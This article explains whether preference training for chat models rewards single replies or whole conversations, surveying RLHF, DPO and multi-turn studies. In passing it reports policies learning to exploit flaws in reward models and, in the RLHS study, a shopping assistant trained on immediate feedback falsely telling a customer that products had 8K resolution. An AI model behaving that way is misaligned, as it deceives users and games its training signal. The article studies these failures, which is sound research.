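# Does preference-based training judge whole conversations or only final replies?

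## How preference training works and what "the whole conversation" can mean

Preference training is a large part of how developers turn a pretrained language model, which only continues text, into a chat assistant. People, or AI models standing in for them, compare two outputs and pick the better one, and the developer then adjusts the chat model to produce more of the kind they picked. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model called the reward model learns to predict those picks and scores the chat model's outputs during training.

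In most published methods, the reward model reads the whole conversation so far, but the comparison and the reward apply only to the latest reply. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early assistant from the AI company Anthropic, whose reward model received the full dialogue as context but "is only trained to evaluate the quality of the final response". The reward model for Meta's chat model, described in *Llama 2* (Touvron and colleagues, 2023), also read earlier turns (a turn is one message from either side) and scored one reply. AI judges often work the same way. The judge prompt in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) contains the conversation and instructions to score candidate answers to the user's last message. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) proposed an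 alternative in *Regressing the Relative Future* and wrote that most preference methods treat every task, even a long dialogue, as single-turn.

Lambert notes in *Training Overview*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that the developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training, and that models such as ChatGPT and Claude now go through many rounds of it. Outsiders can describe the standard published recipe with some confidence, but they can't say how far any leading model departs from it.

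### From a choice between two replies to a trained model

The recipe starts with a pretrained model that has already learned to imitate human-written answers. Three steps follow.

The developer first collects comparisons. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine outputs for the same prompt. A ranking of four outputs yields 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. At Anthropic, crowdworkers held live conversations with the model. At each of the model's turns, they chose between two replies, and the conversation continued from the chosen one. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Raters often disagree in this kind of work. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and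 Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

Next comes the reward model. This is usually a language model whose output layer the developer has replaced with one that produces a single number. Its input is the prompt, which in a chat means the whole history, followed by one candidate reply. Since raters are inconsistent, the developer needs a rule that turns scores into probabilities of being chosen, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

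P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the reward model gives reply A a score of 1.5 and reply B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 raters in 100 would pick A. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice, which is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. If the rater picked A, training moves the two scores slightly further apart. If the rater picked B, it moves them towards each other by a much larger amount. Over tens of thousands of pairs, the scores settle where they best predict the raters' choices.

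The prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 73%, and Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, points out that adding one constant to every score leaves all the predictions unchanged. When two candidate replies share a history, any amount that the reward model adds to both scores because of that history therefore cancels out. The comparison can teach the model which reply suits the history better, but not whether the history was any good. The model may still produce higher scores after some histories than after others, but the comparisons never test those differences, and Bai and colleagues warn that the absolute value of a score has no meaning.

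The last step trains the chat model itself, which the field calls the policy: a rule for choosing a reply given a history. The policy writes a reply to a stored prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (traditionally proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

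training reward = r(history, reply) − β × (divergence from the starting model)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty, which is needed because the reward model is only a proxy for what raters want, and a policy trained against it for long enough learns to exploit its flaws. Bai and colleagues demonstrated this by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one model and used the other as a check. The two models' scores agreed closely early in training, but later the second model scored the policies lower than the first did.

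In the standard setup, the episode ends after the policy writes one reply. Ouyang and colleagues call theirs a "bandit environment", in which the policy receives a prompt and answers it, and the reward model scores the reply. Anthropic also trained its policy on single replies, although its paper at one point describes a full conversation as one "trajectory", the reinforcement learning term for a complete run of behaviour. According to the appendix, the researchers took dialogues from their comparison data, removed the pair of replies at the end, and trained the policy to write one reply in their place. They hoped to train on several replies in a row later, and noted that this would require a separate model to write the user's side.

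*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) introduced DPO, which skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. This works because the best policy for a given reward and drift penalty has an exact formula, set out in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). The formula lets the developer replace the reward in the Bradley-Terry model with a quantity computed from the policy's own probabilities. That quantity includes a term that depends only on the prompt, and the term cancels when two replies to the same prompt are compared. DPO therefore leaves the conversation history unjudged, as training with a reward model does.

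### Three questions in one phrase

Someone who asks whether training considers "the whole conversation" could mean any of the following:

- What does the judge read before deciding?
- What differs between the two options?
- Over what span does the policy maximise reward?

A hypothetical chat with three user messages and three replies shows how the answers differ. The user asks for a Saturday dinner menu for six, and the model proposes lamb stew with carrots and potatoes. The user asks for a shopping list and gets one. After doing the shopping, the user mentions that two of the guests are vegetarian. The third reply could suggest either a chickpea stew that uses up the carrots and potatoes or a mushroom lasagne, for which the user has bought nothing.

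A judge who reads only the last message might well prefer the lasagne, because the reason to choose the chickpeas is in the shopping list earlier in the conversation. The standard setup shows judges this history, so preference training does take context into account.

But the two options differ only in their last reply. Both begin with the model proposing lamb stew without asking who was coming, so the rater's choice between them doesn't show whether that opening was good. To find out, the developer would have to compare this chat with one in which the model began by asking about diets. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) uses comparisons between entire conversations because a reply's long-term effect may not be apparent when a rater judges turn by turn.

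In data like Anthropic's, the opening reply had its own comparison earlier, when it was the latest reply, so early replies do get some judgement. But the rater didn't yet know how the conversation would go. Given a choice between a complete menu and a question about the guests, before any vegetarians had been mentioned, a reasonable person could easily pick the menu.

The span of the reward determines which of the policy's choices share in the credit or blame. If the reward covers only the third reply, training makes the policy better at rescuing dinners that have already gone wrong. If it covers everything from the first reply to the end of the chat, a policy can do even better by asking about diets at the start and avoiding the problem. The judge can be the same in both cases, and can have read every word.

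These answers can vary independently. A developer could have raters compare single replies and still train the policy to maximise the sum of the resulting scores over a full chat. Gao and colleagues instead branch a conversation into two at one reply, let both run to the end, and use the difference between the scores of the finished conversations to train the reply at the branching point.

### Steps inside one reply

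A related debate in AI training uses confusingly similar terms. People disagree about whether to reward a model for its final answer or for the reasoning steps that lead to it. Suppose a student sends one algebra problem, and the model replies with eight lines of working and a number. An outcome reward model, as Lambert describes it, learns from a label that records whether the number is correct. A process reward model learns from a label on each line of the working. All eight lines belong to the same reply, so a developer can label every one and still be doing single-turn training. A developer can also reward a finished conversation without assessing the reasoning steps within it.

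Conversations and chains of reasoning both raise the problem of crediting an early move for a late result, but a conversation also involves a user who responds to what the model says. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on multi-turn interaction, separates static settings, where the history is a fixed transcript, from interactive ones, where the next input depends on what the model has just said. A clarifying question draws out a fact the user would otherwise not have mentioned, whereas nobody responds to a line of algebra. AI agents that call tools partway through a task blur the boundary somewhat, since a compiler's error message depends on the code the model wrote, but a compiler has no goal of its own that unfolds over the exchange.

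### From clips of behaviour to single replies

Learning from preferences doesn't require raters to judge one reply at a time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), raters compared pairs of video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, each clip lasting one to two seconds and containing many steps. The reward model predicted a reward for every step, and the Bradley-Terry formula compared the totals for the two clips. The policy then maximised the sum of predicted rewards over time, so it could accept less reward at one step to get more later. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour.

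Clip length was a practical compromise. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole runs of behaviour. By using short clips, Christiano and colleagues gathered roughly a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human effort. With single frames, they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame. In the Atari games, raters often found longer clips easier to compare because they had more context.

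The clips also generally started from different situations, whereas the replies compared in chat data mostly share a history. A rater could prefer one clip partly because the robot in it was already on its feet, and the reward model could learn from this that some situations are better to be in than others. It can't learn this by comparing two replies that share a history.

Researchers first applied the method to language models on tasks such as summarising a text or continuing it in a given style. A summary has no next turn, so ending the episode there loses nothing. Ouyang and colleagues then applied the same procedure to requests from OpenAI's customers. Their contractors classed only 8.4% of these as chat. Most of the rest were self-contained jobs like drafting, brainstorming and answering questions, so it made sense to judge a single output. A few weeks later, Anthropic's researchers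 applied the procedure to open-ended dialogue and kept the single reply as the unit of training.

In a table comparing classical reinforcement learning with RLHF, Lambert notes that in RLHF the model's output typically does not determine the next prompt, the reward applies to one complete response, and the horizon is often a single step. He adds that developers can model multi-turn exchanges with a longer horizon.

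## What raters compare in a multi-turn chat

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's early assistant and chose between two replies at every turn. In one job, helpfulness, they asked for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults), they tried to draw out something harmful, such as help with planning a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply.

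The first batch of data contained 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 from red-teaming. For the second, the model usually wrote 16 candidate replies, and the researchers used an early reward model to select which ones crowdworkers saw. This batch added 52,000 helpfulness comparisons and 2,000 from red-teaming. The third batch came from models already trained with RLHF and contained 22,000 comparisons, all for helpfulness. Crowdworkers also marked how strongly they preferred their choice. The researchers discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally. They mostly let crowdworkers define "helpful" and "harmful" themselves. They said that lying isn't helpful, but they didn't expect much fact-checking.

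### One path and its dead ends

This procedure can only produce final-turn comparisons, which are pairs of conversations that are identical except for the last reply. The crowdworker chooses between two replies to the same history, and the conversation never continues from the rejected reply.

In a chat of four exchanges, each made up of a user message and a reply, the crowdworker chooses between two possible replies in each exchange. This allows 16 routes through the chat, and the user would probably write different messages along each one. The data contain the one route the crowdworker took and the four rejected replies, which no user ever responded to.

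In the dinner example, if raters preferred a complete menu to a question about the guests, the dataset would not show how the conversation would have continued after the question. Asking it might have revealed the two vegetarians before anyone went shopping.

The choices also shape the histories that later comparisons start from. Crowdworkers continue helpfulness chats from the better reply and red-teaming chats from the more harmful one, so helpfulness chats tend to improve as they go on while red-teaming chats tend to get worse. Bai and colleagues came to see the red-teaming approach as a mistake. They wanted a model that could act as a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the user out of it, but beyond the first exchange their models never learned what a sophisticated answer to a harmful request looks like. They advised others to let users pick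 the better reply instead, although in early trials some crowdworkers got confused when they had to provoke bad behaviour and then choose the least harmful result.

Reward models seem to stay reasonably accurate on longer histories, at least within the range of these chats. Bai and colleagues checked how often their reward models gave the higher score to the reply the crowdworker had picked. Accuracy was somewhat better on the first exchange and nearly constant after that. Reply quality affected accuracy more clearly. Their final reward model matched crowdworkers' choices on 74% of held-out comparisons from the first batch, 70% from the second and 67% from the third, where the replies were generally better and harder to tell apart.

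The steady accuracy across turns is good evidence that the reward model can use context, but it is little evidence of how well the model judges whole conversations, because every test pair compared only final turns.

### Rating the whole conversation as well

Anthropic asked some of its crowdworkers to judge entire conversations. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks, most of them one to four exchanges long. At each turn they chose the more harmful of two replies, and at the end they rated from 0 to 4 how successful they had been in making the assistant say something bad. The researchers used this final rating to compare how well different models resisted attack, but they trained the harmlessness reward model on the turn-by-turn choices.

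Comparing replies at each turn is more practical than rating whole conversations, because a chat of four exchanges gives four comparisons but only one overall rating, and that rating doesn't identify the reply where things went wrong. Whether this method loses anything depends on how well judgements of single replies can substitute for a judgement of the whole conversation.

In *InterMT*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025) had people rate the same conversations both turn by turn and as a whole. AI agents wrote the conversations, which mixed text with images. Raters scored individual turns on four dimensions, such as image quality, and finished conversations on five, such as completeness and awareness of context. The researchers found that a model's replies could score well individually even as the model drifted away from what the user wanted. Over a longer chat, the style became inconsistent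 and the model left out important steps.

They also trained judge models on one kind of label and tested them on the other. Both directions worked to some extent, but going from conversation labels to turn labels was easier than the reverse, which is a disadvantage for developers who have collected only turn labels. However, modelling turn-level preferences captured human judgements better than modelling conversation-level preferences directly. AI judges agreed with people about 60% of the time on single turns and markedly less often on whole conversations. Conversation labels therefore seem to contain information that turn labels lack, but they are harder to learn from and harder for an AI to produce reliably. These chats averaged more than five images each, so the results could differ for text-only chats.

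### Voting on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, originally let visitors compare two separate conversations. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that a visitor writes a prompt and two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor votes for one of them, declares a tie or marks both as bad. Anyone who can't decide after the first replies can keep chatting with both models until they can pick a winner. Each model continues from its own earlier replies, so the two conversations may share only the visitor's messages by the time of the vote.

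It's hard to be sure whether this vote judges the whole conversation. The site gives voters no grading rubric because its designers thought it too difficult to hold so many different people to one. Some voters may consider the entire chat, while others may react only to the latest reply. By design, the people who continue chatting are often those who couldn't choose between the first replies, so the later replies probably influence the vote more.

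Another complication is that the visitor has to answer both models with one message. Suppose one model has asked about the guests' diets and the other has proposed lamb stew. The visitor might write "Two of them are vegetarian," which answers the first model's question and corrects the second model's menu. A visitor talking to only one model might have written something different.

In most votes, the final reply is the only reply, so the distinction between final replies and whole conversations doesn't matter. Chiang and colleagues report an average of 1.3 exchanges per conversation, against 2.3 in Anthropic's data. Since every conversation has at least one exchange, at most about 30% can have more than one, and the share is lower if some have more than two.

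The "both are bad" button records an absolute verdict, which a choice between two replies can't, but absolute verdicts drift. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes on pairs of unchanged models, cast between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1% over the period. Voters became harder to please, yet the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024, when most of the votes were cast. A developer who collected absolute scores for finished conversations to learn which histories are good would have to allow for a similar drift.

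The site has since changed its procedure, with a new interface that LMArena (2025), the organisation running it at the time, launched on 27 May 2025. After each vote, the site draws two new models and gives both the winning reply as context. If the visitor declared a tie or marked both replies as bad, each new model gets the previous reply from its own side. After a decisive vote, the next comparison therefore starts from a shared history, much as in Anthropic's data, except that the earlier replies usually came from other models.

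About 70% of votes are the first in their session. Later votes partly measure how well a model continues a conversation that another model began, and this affects the rankings. When LMArena counted all votes instead of only first votes, the scores of every Gemini model fell and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose. Gemini 2.5 Pro's performance dropped much less between the first and second votes when the previous reply had also come from a Gemini model. The same check gave mixed results for OpenAI's models. LMArena takes the Claude result as a sign of strength in longer conversations. It could also mean that Claude is good at continuing conversations that other models began, which is a different skill from handling a conversation well from the beginning.

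### Building pairs that differ over several turns

People can compare two full conversations, but it takes them much longer than comparing two replies. *MUSIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tried to produce such comparisons without human raters. It criticizes standard preference datasets because most pairs either consist of a single exchange or differ only in the final turn, as would follow from Anthropic's procedure. A reward model trained on these pairs gets little signal about the quality of a whole conversation. The paper used Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K, a public dataset that fits this description and that other developers have used to train some of the strongest open reward models.

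The method takes a conversation from the dataset, keeps a randomly chosen number of its opening exchanges, and continues it in two separate branches for up to five more exchanges each. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro plays both the user and the assistant in each branch. In the good branch, the assistant answers the user's request. In the bad branch, a hidden prompt tells it to invent a request that is "highly relevant but not semantically identical" to the real one and to answer that as well as it can. For example, if the user asked for a shopping list for six, the assistant might give an excellent list of kitchen equipment. The method then removes the hidden prompt and the modified request from the record. The simulated user responds to the conversation in its own branch, and the process repeats at the next exchange.

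The result is two fluent conversations, one of which keeps missing the point. The researchers know which one they spoiled, so nobody has to label them. After removing conversations that were too long, they had about 73,000 original pairs and 31,000 new ones. They trained one reward model on the original pairs alone and another on the combined set, starting both from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small open model from Google.

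The researchers tested the two reward models by using them to steer conversations. Gemini 1.5 Pro again played the user, with opening prompts from Anthropic's data and a second dataset, UltraInteract. The assistant, an unmodified Gemma model, wrote two, four or eight candidate replies at each of three exchanges, and the reward model chose the one that continued the chat, a method called best-of-N. Gemini 1.5 Pro then picked the better of each pair of finished conversations, judging every pair twice with the order swapped.

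Conversations steered by the reward model trained with the added data won more often on both sets of prompts, and the gap generally widened with more candidates. Steering with either reward model easily beat the assistant's default replies. On RewardBench, a standard test made up mainly of single exchanges, overall accuracy rose from 85.7% to 87.2% with the added data. Most of the gain was in reasoning, where accuracy rose from 78.6% to 82.5%. Accuracy also rose by 1.3 points on both harder chat questions and safety, but slipped from 91.9% to 91.6% on ordinary chat.

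These results are encouraging, but Gemini 1.5 Pro was used in nearly every part of the experiment: it wrote the added conversations, played the user in the test and chose the winners. The second reward model may therefore have learned to match Gemini's choices, which may differ from people's. A simple preference for Gemini's writing style can't fully explain the results, though, because Gemini wrote both branches of each training pair. Li and colleagues acknowledge the reliance on AI simulators and judges, and suggest checking the method against human judgements.

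The cause of the improvement is also unclear, because the second reward model trained on more data as well as a different kind of data. Both models trained for the same number of steps, or roughly 2.2 passes through the smaller set and 1.5 through the larger one. The study doesn't include a third model trained with 31,000 extra final-turn pairs, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

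A more basic limitation is that the bad branch's replies are meant to be off target at every exchange, so a judge could often identify the worse conversation by reading any one reply next to the message it answers. The pairs spread the difference over several turns, but they don't capture conversations that fail even though each reply looks fine. They also don't reward an opening question that seems less helpful than a full menu but proves more helpful two exchanges later. The steering test has a similar limit, since the reward model picks the best-looking reply at each exchange and the procedure doesn't test what would happen next.

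### What developers say they reward

Two technical reports from the Chinese company StepFun show why a developer's general description of its training may not settle the matter. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report*, present a voice model and write in their introduction that the reward model learned from "holistic human preference judgments over end-to-end interactions". That sounds like a reward for whole conversations. The method section gives a formula, which in words is:

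judgement = R(dialogue history, policy's reply, reference reply, optional rubric)

The reward model takes the conversation history and compares one new reply with one reference reply to the same history. The developers convert this judgement into a number and train the policy on it. A rubric can include whether the reply still follows an instruction from several turns earlier, so the reward may well depend on the whole conversation so far. But the reward is for a single reply, and its formula has no term for what the user does next.

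This kind of reward may still help in long chats. On Audio MultiChallenge, a test of multi-turn spoken conversation, the new model scored 41.15, up from 24.61 for its predecessor. The developers also used supervised training on multi-turn dialogues before the reward stage, so the gain can't be attributed to the reward alone.

StepFun's other report, *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), is less specific about the version of its model built for live conversation. A reward model again scores candidate replies against reference replies, and rubrics cover coherence across turns and faithfulness to what the user said earlier. Training mixes single prompts with multi-turn dialogues, which are meant to encourage consistency. The report gives no reward formula for this version. Its wording is consistent with rewarding single replies given the conversation history, but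 doesn't quite rule out a broader reward.

The papers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that describe single-reply rewards date from 2022 and 2023, so they can't establish how those companies train their models in 2026. Six of the eight authors of *MUSIC* were at Google DeepMind, but the paper doesn't specify what unit Google rewards when it trains Gemini. Its diagnosis concerns public datasets, and a company's private preference data could be quite different.

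## Whether training optimises the next reply or the rest of the conversation

The published recipes reward single replies, but whether they produce a short-sighted model also depends on what raters look for. One rater may pick the reply that reads better, and another the reply more likely to get the user what they need in the end. Both choices appear in the data as the same kind of record, but they train the policy differently.

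### The two objectives

Let x₁ be the user's first message, y₁ the model's reply to it, x₂ the user's second message, and so on up to y_H, the last of H replies. The history s is everything said up to and including the user's latest message. The policy, written π, gives a probability to each possible reply y after each history s. Leaving aside the penalty for drifting from the starting model, a developer can pursue either of two objectives:

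single-turn: maximise the average of r(s, y), where s comes from a stored set of histories and π writes the reply y

conversation-level: maximise the average of R(x₁, y₁, …, x_H, y_H), where π writes every reply and the user responds to each one

Here r is the score of one reply and R is the score of a finished conversation.

Reinforcement learning researchers call the single-turn version a contextual bandit. The model sees a situation, makes one choice and receives a reward, and its choice has no effect on which situation comes next. The conversation-level version is a Markov decision process, in which each choice helps to determine the next situation. Gao and colleagues treat the transcript so far as the situation, so once the model has replied, only the user's next message is left to chance.

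R scores a whole conversation, so the developer also needs a way to value one reply within it. That is the Q-value:

Q^π(s, y) = the average of R if the model gives reply y after history s and π then writes all the remaining replies

The average covers everything the user might say and everything π might reply. Because this average depends on π, the same reply can have different Q-values for different models. For example, a clarifying question has a much higher Q-value if the model uses the user's answer well than if it ignores the answer.

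### A clarifying question

In the dinner example, the model could open with a menu or with a question about the guests' diets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters who judge each reply on its own give the menu an average of 0.7 and the question 0.4. Let R be 1 if the user ends up with a dinner that everyone can eat, and 0 otherwise. The Q-value of each reply is then the probability that R is 1, say 40% after the menu and 90% after the question.

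Single-turn training makes the menu more likely because the menu scores 0.7 and the question 0.4, while conversation-level training makes the question more likely because it scores 0.9 and the menu 0.4. More ratings of the same kind wouldn't change the single-turn result, since 0.7 and 0.4 are already accurate averages of what these raters think.

Rewarding the whole conversation favours a question only when the expected gain outweighs the user's effort in answering it. If the developer subtracts a penalty c from R for that effort, asking is better only while c is below 0.5. If the user has already said that everyone eats everything, both replies might succeed 90% of the time, and the question would waste the user's effort. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) describes a benchmark that scores models on when they ask and when they stop. Meta's Llama 4 Scout had a high success rate on it but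 a lower reward, because its conversations ran longer than necessary.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) point out in *CollabLLM* that adding up single-reply scores over a chat can give a high total even when the result isn't good. If the user wants an engaging article, a model can write a helpful introduction and a helpful conclusion that don't fit together. The model might have done better to ask whether the conclusion should keep the tone of the introduction.

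Adding up scores also causes a problem because the comparisons determine only the differences between scores. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows that adding a constant to every score can change which behaviour is best when some runs last longer than others.

In the dinner example, suppose that the immediate menu ends the chat, while the question leads to a second reply that scores 0.8. The totals are 0.7 for the menu and 1.2 for the question, so the question has the higher total. If the developer subtracts 1 from every score, the totals become −0.3 and −0.8, and the menu has the higher total. Both sets of scores fit the comparisons equally well.

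### What raters can't see yet

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* argues against rating intermediate replies at all. People usually want a chatbot to answer directly, but asking for details may be better when the chatbot lacks information it needs. A rater can hardly tell which is better without seeing how the user answers the question and what the chatbot does with the answer. The researchers warn that collecting preferences on intermediate replies could therefore introduce "destructive biases". They also give the example of a seller whose opening price looks too high. The offer seems like a mistake when judged alone, but it may be part of a strategy that leads to a better sale.

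This argument applies even to careful raters. To estimate the question's Q-value in the dinner example, a rater would have to guess whether the user, a stranger, knows the guests' diets. The rater would then have to guess whether this particular model, which the developer is still changing, would write a suitable menu once it knew the diets.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that the resulting errors favour answers over clarifying questions. Annotators may prefer a complete answer that presumes too much, because a question looks unfinished by comparison. The researchers speculated that this was why the leading models of the time often answered ambiguous requests without asking what the user meant.

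They tested a related idea on short factual questions, many of them ambiguous. They taught three small models to ask for clarification before answering, then trained them further on preferences between candidate clarifying questions. In one version, the preferences came from an existing reward model trained on more than 3.8 million single-turn comparisons. In another, a simulated user replied to each candidate question, a model gave its final answer, and the preference depended on whether it was the answer the user wanted.

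The researchers measured performance with F1, which compares the set of answers a system gives with the set that users expected. The three models scored between 4.4 and 5.6 points higher when trained on preferences based on the final answer than when trained on the reward model's preferences. Compared with the models' earlier training, the reward model's preferences raised one model's score by 2.4 points and changed the other two by less than a point.

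The result supports looking ahead, but it isn't a clean test of the argument about raters. The labels based on final answers used the correct answers, which the reward model didn't have, so some of the gain may come from better information rather than from looking ahead. Zhang and colleagues also tried scoring questions by how probable the correct answers became afterwards. This method looks ahead too, but the Llama 2 model did slightly worse with it than with the reward model's preferences. The main comparison also concerned which question to ask, and didn't measure how often human raters prefer a presumptuous answer to a good question.

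### Raters who think ahead

The argument so far assumes that raters judge a reply only by its content. But a person choosing between the menu and the question might well think, "The menu is no use if somebody can't eat it," and pick the question. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) works out what follows if raters consistently judge replies by their effect on the rest of the conversation.

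They use a quantity called the optimal advantage:

A*(s, y) = Q*(s, y) − V*(s)

Q* is the Q-value when the best possible policy writes the rest of the conversation, and V*(s) is the highest Q* that any reply can achieve after history s. The advantage is therefore zero for the best reply and negative for every other reply. It measures how much the model gives up by choosing that reply. A rater who thinks ahead chooses between two replies according to their advantages:

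P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(A*(s, A) − A*(s, B))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the advantage in place of the reward. Both replies have the same history, so V*(s) cancels, leaving only the difference between their Q* values. A reward model that fits these choices learns which reply has the better long-run prospects, even though the rater never saw the rest of the conversation.

For the dinner example, suppose that 40% and 90% are the success rates with the best possible continuation. V* is then 0.9, and the two kinds of rater give these results:

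| Reply | Score when raters judge the reply alone | Q* | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu at once | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| Question about diets | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 |

About 57% of raters who judge the reply alone choose the menu (sigmoid(0.3)), while about 62% of raters who think ahead choose the question (sigmoid(0.5)). If the developer runs the same single-turn training on each set of choices, the policy learns to give the menu from the first set and to ask the question from the second. Training on single replies therefore does not necessarily make a model short-sighted.

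Knox and colleagues apply this reading to the published training of ChatGPT, Llama 2 and Anthropic's early assistant. In reinforcement learning, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count:

total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Treating a chat as a series of bandit problems amounts to setting the discount factor γ to zero, so that nothing after the current reply counts. The researchers call this an unexplained decision if the scores are rewards for single replies. It does no harm if the scores are advantages. Assuming the policy continues perfectly after its first reply, asking gets 0 + γ × 0 = 0 and giving the menu gets −0.5 + γ × 0 = −0.5. Asking scores higher for any value of γ because the advantage already accounts for the rest of the conversation.

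In that case, a developer who added up the learned scores over the conversation would be solving a problem the raters had already solved. Adding them up could even make the results worse, because real reward models are approximate and their top score in each situation won't be exactly zero. Knox and colleagues found that, in simulated grid worlds with artificial preferences, picking the highest-scoring action each time sometimes worked much better than treating the scores as rewards to add up.

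However, this theory doesn't fully fit an actual chat model, because Q* assumes that every later reply will be optimal. Suppose the current model handles the user's answer badly, so that it succeeds only 30% of the time if it asks the question first, but 40% of the time if it gives the menu at once. A rater who imagines a competent follow-up will still choose the question, although this model would do better to give the menu. The developer needs a forecast about the model that will actually continue the conversation.

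### Evidence on how raters judge

In simple tasks, people seem to think ahead. Knox and colleagues taught paid participants a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid, with rewards expressed in dollars. The participants then chose between pairs of short driving segments. Excluding people who had misunderstood the game left 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

The study compared two explanations of people's choices. The usual one is that people add up the rewards earned within each segment. The other is that they judge how far each segment departs from the best possible driving. The two explanations predict different choices between, for example, a car speeding towards a brick wall it hasn't yet hit and a car that has scraped a wall but escaped a crash. The first car has lost no reward so far, but most people would rather be in the second.

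The second explanation fitted better, with an average prediction loss of 0.57 against 0.62, where random guessing gives 0.69. That is roughly like giving the participants' actual choices a 57% chance instead of 54%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Among pairs of segments with the same difference in rewards earned, people still tended to favour the segment that improved the car's position more. So they took the future into account, but neither explanation came close to predicting every choice.

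The game was also easier to judge than a chat. The participants had practised it, could see the whole map and knew what every square was worth, and there was no user who might respond unpredictably. The researchers acknowledge that their explanation assumes people can recognise good decisions, which is less true where people lack expertise.

A rater can also think ahead and be wrong about what comes next. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot looking for treasure. Someone who mistakenly believes that the left edge of the map connects to the right may prefer the robot to go left. A learning system that assumes this person's beliefs are correct will infer that something valuable is on the left. Similarly, in the dinner example, a rater who cares about the outcome would still pick the menu if they believed that hosts always mention dietary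 restrictions in their first message.

Marklund and Van Roy propose modelling each choice with the sum of two separate quantities, the reward within the segment and the person's own estimate of what will follow. They call this sum the bootstrapped return and prove that, under certain conditions, it lets a learner recover what people want even when their expectations are wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same model of choice. In chess, for instance, a learner could work out that people like capturing the queen because they expect it to help win the game, not for its own sake. But even after the developer has separated the goal from the forecast, the policy has to learn how to reach the goal over many moves, so this remedy still needs the multi-turn objective.

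A rater's forecast may also depend on the reply itself, which is a more worrying kind of error because training can exploit it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained two versions of a shopping assistant, using a language model in place of human raters. The simulated rater gave feedback on one version straight after the interaction, and on the other only after learning whether the product met the customer's requirement. Then 200 people shopped with one version or the other. They couldn't see the products' features, so they had to rely on what the assistant told them.

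Right after deciding whether to buy, participants rated the two assistants almost the same, at 3.74 out of 5 for the one trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the other. Once buyers had learned whether their purchase did what they needed, the first assistant's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for the first assistant and 23% for the second. In one example, an assistant trained on immediate feedback told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two products had it, when neither did.

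This is stronger evidence than the delivery game about how forecasts fail with chatbots, because the participants were real people making decisions based on what a chatbot told them. However, Liang and colleagues designed the setting so that customers depended on the assistant for the facts, which isn't true of many chats. The participants gave their first rating after the whole exchange, not after one reply, so waiting until the end of a conversation doesn't help if the consequences come later.

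Raters' judgments also depend on how the developer asks for them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to get people to compare segments in particular ways in similar driving tasks. They showed some participants the relevant totals, trained others to use a given rule, and changed only the wording of the question for a third group. Each method had a significant effect for at least one way of judging. The training didn't carry over to a new task, possibly because it tired people out.

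A developer could therefore ask chat raters which reply is more likely to get the user what they need by the end of the conversation, instead of leaving "helpful" undefined as Anthropic mostly did in 2022. Raters might then choose with more foresight, but they would still lack the same facts. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also write that, as far as they know, training pipelines don't yet make wide use of multi-turn preferences.

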